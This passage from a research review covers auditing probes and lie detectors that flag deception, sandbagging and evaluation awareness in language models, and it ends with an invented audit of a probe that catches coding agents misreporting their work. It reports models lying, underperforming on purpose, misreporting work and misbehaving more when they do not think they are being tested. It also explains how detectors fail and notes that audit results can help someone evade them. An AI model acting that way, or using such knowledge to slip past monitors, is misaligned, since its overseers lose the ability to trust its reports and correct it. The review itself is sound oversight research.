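Here the data probably did favor the wrong cue, the instruction to underperform, which predicts sandbagging very well because it usually causes it. If a new probe trained without the instruction's tokens still does much worse, the developer needs examples of models that underperform without being told to, and those examples may contain little that a probe can detect.

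Probes that seem to detect whether a model knows it is being tested have a similar problem. Test questions usually come in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two design and rewritten prompts to partly separate a prompt's format from its context. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and did not generalize to free-form prompts.

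Other probes have worked without obvious clues in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe succeeded on two models with matching transcripts, which shows that a probe can detect lies that the text does not reveal. This result does not show that most probes do so.

*AgentDecept* shows that probes can also detect false reports from the text alone. Its probes were trained on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model read transcripts of Gemini agents at work. The probes had no access to the Gemini agents' internal states, so they could rely only on what GLM could compute from the transcripts, such as a conflict between an agent's report and an earlier error message.

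At a false positive rate of 5% per harmless turn, the falsification probe still caught all 37 falsifying runs. But agents' runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the probe would flag more than half of honest runs of that length at least once.

### Honest statements that look deceptive

If a deception probe tracks intent, it should not flag false statements made without intent to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on the instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie.

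The tests used several kinds of harmless falsehood. In one, the model completed a factual statement sarcastically. In another, it played a game in which every answer had to be wrong. It also answered as an alien or a medieval peasant, whose mistakes come from ignorance. In the remaining tests, the model repeated lies from the role-playing data without lying itself. It recited them as an actor in rehearsal (for example, a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery), paraphrased them, or translated them into Spanish.

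| Harmless task | Share that the probes flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answer game, counterfactual statements, recital | 87 to 100% for both probes |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction-pair probe, 96% for the role-playing probe |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect the intent to deceive, and that they may respond to role-play, false information or deception as a topic. On single tasks, the probes flagged translations less often than recitals, even though both repeat a lie, which suggests that they do not respond to deceptive content alone. The actor's role may explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that the polite explanations often included in paraphrases and translations diluted the signal from the lie, since each probe's score is an average over the whole response.

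Whether these alarms are mistakes also depends on the definition of deception. Under the definition Smith and colleagues use, an actor reciting a line deceives no one. Hollinsworth and colleagues define deception as saying something the model believes to be false, so under their definition a probe that flags a wrong answer in a game is correct, even though an operator would not want the alarm.

The peasant test shows how much two probes for the same purpose can differ. An auditor who tested only the instruction-pair probe would have concluded that the peasant persona caused almost no false alarms. The researchers applied both probes to the same model, so the difference comes from the probes' training data. Role and deception are closely linked in the role-playing data, which may be why the probe trained on it raised more false alarms on every task. In the instruction pairs, both the honest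 and the deceptive prompt include an instruction to pretend to be someone, so role-play alone does not separate them.

### The instruction behind a deception probe

The wording of the instruction pairs affects the probe's performance more than almost any other training choice. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new pairs, 16 of them aimed at a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

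| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture the intent to deceive and not the content of the statements. They are right to rule out content, because the statements are the same in both versions. But for the same reason, the result does not favor intent over anything else the instruction changes. A probe that detected a persona, or the trace of the word "deceptive", would also depend heavily on the instruction and hardly at all on the facts.

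The percentages also reflect how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried dozens of instructions but only three layers on Gemma. With a narrower range of instructions, the percentage in the first row would have been smaller. The similar result on a much larger model suggests the general pattern is not specific to Gemma.

No single instruction worked on every dataset, which is the more useful finding for a developer. Across ten deception datasets, the usual instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best type of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose using the test labels. On one part of MASK, where the usual probe had done worse than guessing, an instruction about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

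A fairer test is to choose the instruction in advance. The researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and tested the probe designed for that type. The matching probe beat the usual one in 12 of the 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight. Targeted instructions therefore help, though partly because many of them pick up a similar signal. For example, the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were strongly correlated.

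Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the usual probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the usual probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not.

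Separate probes, each trained on part of one dataset, reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers in those nine. But a probe could also score this high by using shortcuts peculiar to its dataset, so these results don't show that any of the probes found a general sign of deception.

### Components that transfer to new kinds of deception

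Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe's input that still works on new kinds of deception. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses from role-playing scenarios. In testing, its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

The researchers then broke the role-playing activations down into *principal components*. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. From the first 100 components, a greedy search started with none and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the probe's AUROC on the new data. The probe learned its weights only from the role-playing data, but the search used labels from the new data to select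 the probe's components. The researchers measured the final AUROC on examples that the search had not used.

| Deception probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search needed about 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. Using only those components, a probe trained on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. On a third dataset, where the model had to deny its insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, so it had less room to improve.

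The components the original probe relied on most were almost never the ones that transferred. Of the 15 with the largest weights, only one was in the set for insider trading reports, and only one was in the set for sandbagging. A probe restricted to the heavily weighted components transferred about as poorly as the original. An auditor who measured reliance on the role-playing data would therefore have identified what the probe used but learned almost nothing about which of those components to keep.

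The search result does not prove that the selected components represent deception. Suppose a probe has learned the score 0.6*c*₁ + 0.4*c*₂, and that deceptive role-playing responses are at (1, 1) and honest ones at (−1, −1). In the new data, deceptive responses are at (−1, 1) and honest ones at (1, −1). The probe gives the deceptive responses −0.2 and the honest ones 0.2, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Without *c*₁, it gives them 0.4 and −0.4 and ranks them correctly. A search with access to the new labels will drop *c*₁ whatever the two components mean. Among 100 components, many will correlate with deception in the same direction in both datasets by coincidence. Testing on held-out examples from the new data does not rule this out, because the same correlations hold there too.

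If the search had found a general representation of deception, it should have chosen many of the same components for each dataset. Yoo and Skapars list sets of 13, 7 and 15 components. Only five components appear in more than one set, and random sets of these sizes would share about four.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because it did not use the new data to choose components. For each component, the researchers showed a language model the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and asked the model to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They did this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating both times. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe that read only the 19 components reached 0.881 on insider trading reports, most of the way to the search result,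 but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The heavily weighted components that Yoo and Skapars describe mostly reflected surface habits, such as beginning an answer with "No".

Yoo and Skapars compare the restricted and unrestricted probes only on the new datasets, and don't report how well the restricted probes do on role-playing. If they do as well there as the unrestricted probes, the role-playing data didn't determine which components a probe should use, and the unrestricted probes ended up with the wrong ones. If they do worse, the surface habits improved accuracy on role-playing, so training on that data favored using them.

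In other tests, transfer has been perfect. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on lies about one subject and tested on lies about two others. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. The researchers caution that all the lies followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognize. The test shows that the probe did not depend on geography or science, but finding out whether it depended on the template would require testing it on lies in a new format.

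### Lie detectors that read text

A fully fine-tuned language model is a far more flexible detector than a linear probe, but it can fail in the same way. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, research from Anthropic's fellowship program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of models in 12 settings. To identify lies, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 checked the results. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the model in it had lied.

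Each detector was trained on half of the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and combining more datasets did not help with unfamiliar lies.

In one exception, a detector trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't make pictures out of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. This suggests the detector had learned to recognize models pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

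Detectors may have learned the wrong cue from some of the training data. In a pair of chess examples from Hopkins and colleagues, the lying model was told it would be deleted if it played too well, while the honest model received no threat. A detector could separate such a pair by recognizing the threat. In another setting, a star marked one of the answers, and the model chose that answer and then explained its choice without mentioning the star. If the honest examples contain no star, a detector could classify the examples by the star alone. A detector that learned either cue would miss lies told without it and could wrongly flag honest answers given under pressure.

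The labels were also uncertain, and GPT-5's check changed about a quarter of them. The largest changes were in sycophancy, where the first labels had counted every switch to the user's opinion as a lie, although models sometimes change their answers at random. A detector trained on those labels would have been correct, according to them, to flag any such switch, whether or not the model was lying. The main experiments used the corrected labels, but the researchers still found them hard to trust.

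Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about its own transcripts. This is good evidence that the transcripts contained enough information to identify the lies, but it does not show that the model recognized deception itself, because it could read the same threats and instructions as the smaller detectors. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that when the system prompt openly orders the model to lie, detecting the lie is trivial for anyone who can read that prompt.

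## How can an auditor find out what a detector relies on?

An auditor can use five steps, each of which provides information the others don't. The auditor first identifies the decision at stake and the change in conditions that matters for it, then scrambles signals in the finished detector, edits its input text, trains other detectors that score equally well, and labels real cases where the candidate signals point to different classifications. The first three steps require no retraining and are sometimes enough to settle the decision.

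### Name the decision and the shift

The right test depends on how the answer will be used. A developer who wants to stop collecting a signal can retrain the detector without it and measure the error. An operator deciding whether to keep a detector after an update to the monitored model needs to test that same detector under the conditions the update will bring.

An auditor needs to ask whether a detector is robust to a specific shift in its inputs, because it can cope with one shift and fail under another. No detector that Kramár and colleagues compared was best under every shift. Their simplest linear probe missed 14% of short requests for cyberattacks but 99% of those inside very long prompts, where averaging over all the tokens dilutes a brief harmful passage. A variant that instead uses the highest moving average missed 2% of the requests in long prompts, but it flagged 14% of harmless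 long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The auditor should also set the alarm threshold and the weight of each kind of error in advance. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. With those weights, a signal that prevents false alarms can matter more than one that helps catch attacks.

Finally, the auditor lists the candidate signals. The auditor won't test an unlisted signal individually, but the next step can show that the list is incomplete.

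### Scramble signals in the detector in use

The auditor leaves the detector and its threshold unchanged, shuffles each candidate signal among the test conversations, and counts the verdicts that change. For a probe, the auditor first needs to estimate each signal's direction in activation space, which can be done with pairs of texts that differ only in that signal. The auditor then swaps the part of the activations along that direction between conversations. As a control, the auditor makes swaps of similar size along a random direction.

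The auditor next shuffles signals in groups, because several may carry the same information. If the detector still performs much better than chance after the auditor shuffles all the listed signals together, it must be using something else.

A large change in verdicts shows that this detector depends on the signal, at least for the combinations that the shuffling created. An auditor would need other evidence to tell whether the dependence is a defect, or whether another detector would have it too.

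### Edit the text

Some shuffled activations correspond to no text that anyone could write. The auditor can avoid this problem by editing the text instead, and needs two kinds of edits. The first kind changes only the signal, for example by removing all talk of deception from a transcript in which the model still deceives. The second changes only the label. A detector that relies only on the signal will fail both tests, while one that uses both the signal and the label may pass some tests of each kind. Rewriting can also shift a score by itself, so the auditor should include paraphrases that preserve both the signal and the label.

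An auditor can also use edits to check importance scores from an ablation. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, using detectors that tell AI-written text from human writing. Each detector computes a weighted sum of SAE features, and a language model writes a short description of each feature. The researchers measured a feature's importance as the average change in the detector's score when they set that feature to zero.

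They then gave the language model a document and the description of one feature, and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. If the importance scores are right, removing the most important features from the text should change the detector's score the most. Dugan and colleagues tested three versions of the detector on two datasets, with and without a filter that excludes features whose descriptions predict their activity poorly.

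| Dataset | Rank correlation between importance and effect of paraphrasing | Features for which both had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Academic peer reviews | 0.69 to 0.81 | 89 to 99% |
| Texts on many subjects, from 41 language models | 0.36 to 0.62 | 60 to 81% |

The scores for peer reviews therefore held up well, perhaps partly because Dugan and colleagues measured changes in the detector's score rather than its accuracy. In the *A* and *B* example, setting *A* to zero reduces the score but leaves every verdict correct, so redundancy hides the effect on accuracy but not on the score.

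The weaker results on varied texts could come from worse importance scores or worse edits. In one version, paraphrasing changed the targeted feature by 0.25 on a normalized scale and the other features by 0.22, so it hardly isolated the target. Poor edits can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was only 0.41 in another version where the edits were much more selective (0.38 against 0.12). The descriptions are also imperfect. A feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" may be described as "the word Tom", and an edit based on that description would remove the wrong words.

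Accurate importance scores do not make a detector trustworthy. The peer-review task was so easy that a classifier based on grammar and punctuation also reached an AUROC of 1.00. One of the most important features was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The detector relies on this quirk and could lose the signal if a new model formats its reviews differently.

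The audit's results can also help someone evade the detector. When the language model received the list of active features and rewrote each AI-written text three times, 60 to 100% of the texts passed as human. When it was only asked to sound more human, at most 8.7% passed. An operator may therefore want to keep detailed audit results private.

### Train other detectors that score equally well

To find out whether other detectors would also depend on the signal, the auditor needs some with similar held-out scores. A group of models that perform about equally well is called a Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes three ways to explore one: list every member, sample some, or search for members with a particular property. Only the last two are practical for most detectors.

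Sampling works better if the training data vary as well as the settings. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial dataset in which no model could classify half of the cases better than by guessing. Equally good models should disagree on those cases. But 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 examples disagreed too little on them, even with different depths and seeds. When 200 trees were each trained on a fresh draw of 800 of those examples, they came close to the true level of disagreement.

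A modest sample of models can also show nearly as many conflicting predictions as the complete set. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 small decision trees on data about reoffending, and the trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people. The figure for the complete set of more than two million trees was 52%. This is encouraging, but nobody can make the same comparison for neural networks.

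For probes, the auditor should vary the training conversations, the layer, the penalty on large weights, and perhaps how the probe combines tokens. Changing only the random seed makes too little difference. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced the test error by only 0.003 in the median case, while the best architecture had a test error 0.039 lower than the simplest linear probe. The seed they kept was often much worse on the shifted tests than the best of the 100.

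The auditor then repeats the scrambling and the edits on every detector whose held-out score is close enough, and reports the lowest and highest results. A wide range shows that the data did not determine what a detector relies on. A narrow range is harder to interpret, because ordinary training may keep producing similar detectors even when different ones exist.

### Search for detectors that differ

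Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for those others directly. They train several models at once on the same data and penalize each pair for using the same features. The penalty compares the models' input gradients, which list how much the output would change if each input rose slightly:

*penalty* = cos²(angle between the two gradients)

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a linear probe, the gradient is the list of weights. A second penalty keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural data vary. Without it, models could keep the first penalty low by reacting to isolated pixels or to other differences that no real input would contain.

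They tested this on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles indicated the same label. In each test, three of the tiles were random, so only a model that used the fourth could succeed. The table shows the accuracy of the best of eight models on each test, after some further fine-tuning.

| Informative tile | Standard training | Teney and colleagues' method | Training on the test conditions |
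|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With standard training, the model used only the digit. An auditor who retrained it with new seeds could easily have concluded that learning from the data required the digit, even though any of the four tiles would have been enough.

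In a second experiment, which is closer to a probe, Teney and colleagues froze a network that detects tumors in tissue images and retrained only a linear classifier on its last layer. Different random seeds gave nearly the same classifier each time, with 68.4% accuracy on images from hospitals not in the training data. With both constraints, the best of 12 classifiers reached 81.6%, so the frozen features already contained a better signal that standard training had not used.

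However, the researchers used test labels to pick the best classifier. Accuracy on the original hospitals did not identify it, and the best classifier for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. A small labelled sample would have been enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

An auditor who uses this method should compare verdicts as well as gradients. The detectors with *w* = 0.51 and *w* = 0.49 have almost parallel gradients (a penalty of 0.998), yet they give opposite verdicts whenever *A* and *B* disagree.

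### Label the cases where the signals disagree

To learn which signal will accompany real misbehavior after conditions change, the auditor has to find real conversations in which the candidate signals disagree and establish what happened in each. If the detectors in the set rely on different signals, the conversations they disagree on are good ones to check.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turns this into a training method. For example, a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand could learn either the animal or the background. The method trains a network with several outputs. All of them must fit the labelled data, but their predictions on unlabelled data from the new conditions must be as statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because an output that reverses another's answers uses the same feature. A person then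 labels the cases on which the outputs differ most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the output that gets the most right.

The method needs few labels because each one is informative. In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, it did better with four labels from the new conditions than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. But the unlabelled data must include examples where the misleading feature conflicts with the correct one. If every cow in the data stands on grass, the method cannot separate the two outputs.

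Disagreement can also serve as a warning before anyone labels anything. When two detectors give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of conversations, then

*error of the first* + *error of the second* ≥ *d*

so at least one of them has an error rate of *d*/2 or more. Suppose two probes each had 2% error in testing but disagree on 20% of new traffic. At least one now has an error rate of 10% or higher.

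Two detectors that always agree may both be wrong. If they have the same training set, they share its mislabelled examples and its gaps. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that successful deception probes all depend on the model lying, which creates a conflict between what it outputs and what it represents as true. A model that sincerely believed in a harmful goal might have no such conflict, so the probes could all agree that nothing was wrong.

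Labeling the cases where two detectors disagree is a good way to choose between them, but an auditor can't use those labels alone to estimate how often either one fails, because they leave out the cases both get wrong. For that, the auditor also needs a labeled random sample.

### Should the auditor make the detectors agree?

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to remove the disagreement instead of investigating it. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, they propose three methods and test them on sets of 25 models for predicting income, reoffending, relocation and travel time.

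Their most effective method, *pairwise reconciliation*, finds the two models that disagree most on labelled validation data. It takes the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other, and identifies the model with the larger error there. It then shifts that model's predictions on those cases by

*shift* = λ(*average label* − *average prediction*) + (1 − λ)(*average of all models* − *average prediction*)

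where λ sets how much the labels count compared with the consensus. Suppose the worse model gives an average probability of 0.8, a quarter of the cases are positive, and the average over all models is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the shift is −0.425, which lowers the model's average to 0.375. If this reduces the error enough, the method applies the same shift to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.

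On the reoffending data, reconciliation reduced the rate of disagreement by 99.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose slightly. That is a good result for someone who needs consistent decisions, but reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share, as Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't help in the *A* and *B* example, because the detectors agree on every validation case and fail only later.

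*Local patching*, another of the methods, corrects a model's prediction for a new case when its predictions for similar validation cases are consistently too high or too low. This can fix a bias that the new case shares with those cases, provided the validation data contain similar cases.

The third method, *outlier correction*, would be risky for a safety detector. It finds examples whose labels contradict the good models' average prediction, flips those labels in the training data, and can then retrain the models. A new kind of deception that every detector misses would look like such an outlier, and the method would relabel it as honest. An auditor should record and examine disagreements and outliers before anyone corrects them.

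### An invented audit

The following audit is hypothetical. A company uses a linear probe to catch coding agents that misreport their work. At its current threshold, the probe catches 90% of 200 deceptive test runs and flags 1% of 2,000 honest ones. The company is about to switch to a version of the model that rarely discusses deception in its written reasoning, and must decide whether to keep the probe.

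The auditor lists two candidate signals. One is *contradiction*, where the agent's report conflicts with the log of its actions. The other is *talk*, where the agent's reasoning mentions deceiving someone. Contradiction occurs in every deceptive test run and no honest one. Talk occurs in 190 of the deceptive runs and 20 of the honest ones.

Only ten deceptive runs contain no talk, and the probe catches three of them. With so few cases, its true catch rate on such runs could be from about 11 to 60%, so the auditor goes through the other tests. To compare the probe with other detectors, the auditor trains 60 probes on different samples of runs, layers and penalties. At the same false positive rate, 42 of them have catch rates within two percentage points of the deployed probe's. Two points is about the standard error of the test.

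| Test | Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without talk | New probe catches 89% | A probe can do without talk on data like these |
| Shuffle talk | Catches 36% of deceptive runs, flags 6% of honest ones | The deployed probe depends heavily on talk |
| Shuffle contradiction | Catches 60%, flags 4% | The deployed probe also uses contradiction |
| Shuffle both as a pair | Catches 9%, flags 9% | No other signal helps this probe much on these data |
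| Remove talk from 100 deceptive transcripts | Catches fall from 93 to 31 | The dependence on talk also appears in realistic text |
| Add talk to 100 honest transcripts | False alarms rise from 0 to 58 | Talk alone is often enough to raise an alarm |
| Shuffle talk in the 42 similar probes | Catch rates fall by 11 to 70 points | The training data did not determine how much a probe uses talk |
| Test on 40 real deceptive runs without talk | Deployed probe catches 11, least talk-dependent probe catches 30 | The second probe is better for the shift the company expects |

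An auditor who had read only the first row might have told the company that talk doesn't matter. The second row supports the opposite conclusion because it covers the probe the company is actually using.

The last row comes from a trial of the new model. A script found runs in which the report contradicted the log and the reasoning contained no talk. Reviewers then removed runs in which the agent might have misread the log. Based on the remaining 40 runs, the deployed probe probably catches between 16 and 43% of such cases, and the other probe probably catches between 60 and 86%. The reviewers also labelled 40 honest runs that contained talk. The deployed probe flagged 25 of these, and the other probe flagged 4.

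The company should switch probes, but the audit does not show that the new probe detects an intent to deceive. The probe might flag any contradiction between a report and a log, including innocent mistakes. The runs that the reviewers removed would help test this, because in some of them the agent contradicted the log without meaning to deceive.

### What if the labels are unreliable?

The invented company could check reports against a log, but in many settings nobody can tell with confidence whether a model deceived anyone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label reliably.

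Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, with no thought of what its owner will believe. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be responding to the name.

A model may also be playing along with a story. When a MASK prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent lying to the president, its reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

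Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. After a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to contradict this. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore not have been a lie.

This audit would be impossible if researchers took the easiest solution and labelled a run as deceptive when the model's written reasoning mentions deception, because the auditor could then never find a run labelled deceptive without such a mention. Smith and colleagues also consider training models to hold beliefs known to be false, but researchers then have to check whether the model really holds them. Settings where agents act offer better evidence because an action can contradict a statement, although a reflex could also explain the contradiction.

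Random labelling errors are less likely to mislead an auditor than systematic ones. Suppose one probe is right on 90% of the conflict cases and another on 10%. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the probes appear to be right on 74% and 26%, so the auditor still picks the better one. But if the labellers count all role-play as deception, a probe that detects role-play will look best however many cases they label. The auditor can label the same cases under two or more definitions of deception and check whether the ranking of the probes changes.

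The earlier steps are less vulnerable. An auditor can remove the talk from transcripts and count how many verdicts change without deciding whether the model was deceptive. Changed verdicts show that the probe uses talk, but the auditor still needs a definition of deception to say whether it should.

### Is the audit worth the cost?

Training many probes usually takes little computation, because a developer can store the activations once and reuse them. Kramár and colleagues did this to train each probe design with 100 random seeds. Very long prompts are an exception, because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory, and training on them took 22 times as much computation. Retraining a text classifier built from a language model also takes a lot of computation, but an auditor can train a handful instead of hundreds, and can still scramble and edit the inputs of the one in use.

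Labelling can be the larger expense, so it helps to choose carefully which conversations to label. If two detectors disagree on 1% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten disagreements. An auditor can instead run both detectors on 10,000 unlabelled conversations, find about 100 disagreements, and have people label only those.

### Are varied tests enough?

A more basic objection is that an operator needs a detector that works, whatever it relies on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should measure progress by performance on concrete tasks, because they can easily fool themselves otherwise. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalize better to new data, but tests mostly showed otherwise. Dugan and colleagues found the opposite for AI-written text, and neither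 result was predictable from how the detectors work. On one of Dugan and colleagues' new test sets, a detector of this kind had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a fine-tuned network that had done better on the original data.

Test results are all the operator needs if the tests cover every condition the detector will meet, but they may not. The DeepMind team acknowledges that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They also describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested.

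*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* applies this to deception probes. It argues that a developer can build a probe without understanding the model, but that someone will need that understanding to validate it. The essay considers probes reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the text. The text may not show whether a model is internally deceiving someone, so more tests do not help unless their labels are right.

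Adding more kinds of test also helps only with the shifts those tests represent. For example, different tumor classifiers were best for different hospitals. Knowing what a detector relies on helps the operator decide which test to add. In the invented audit, the original test set had only ten deceptive runs without talk, and the company had no reason to collect more until the auditor found that the probe depended on talk.
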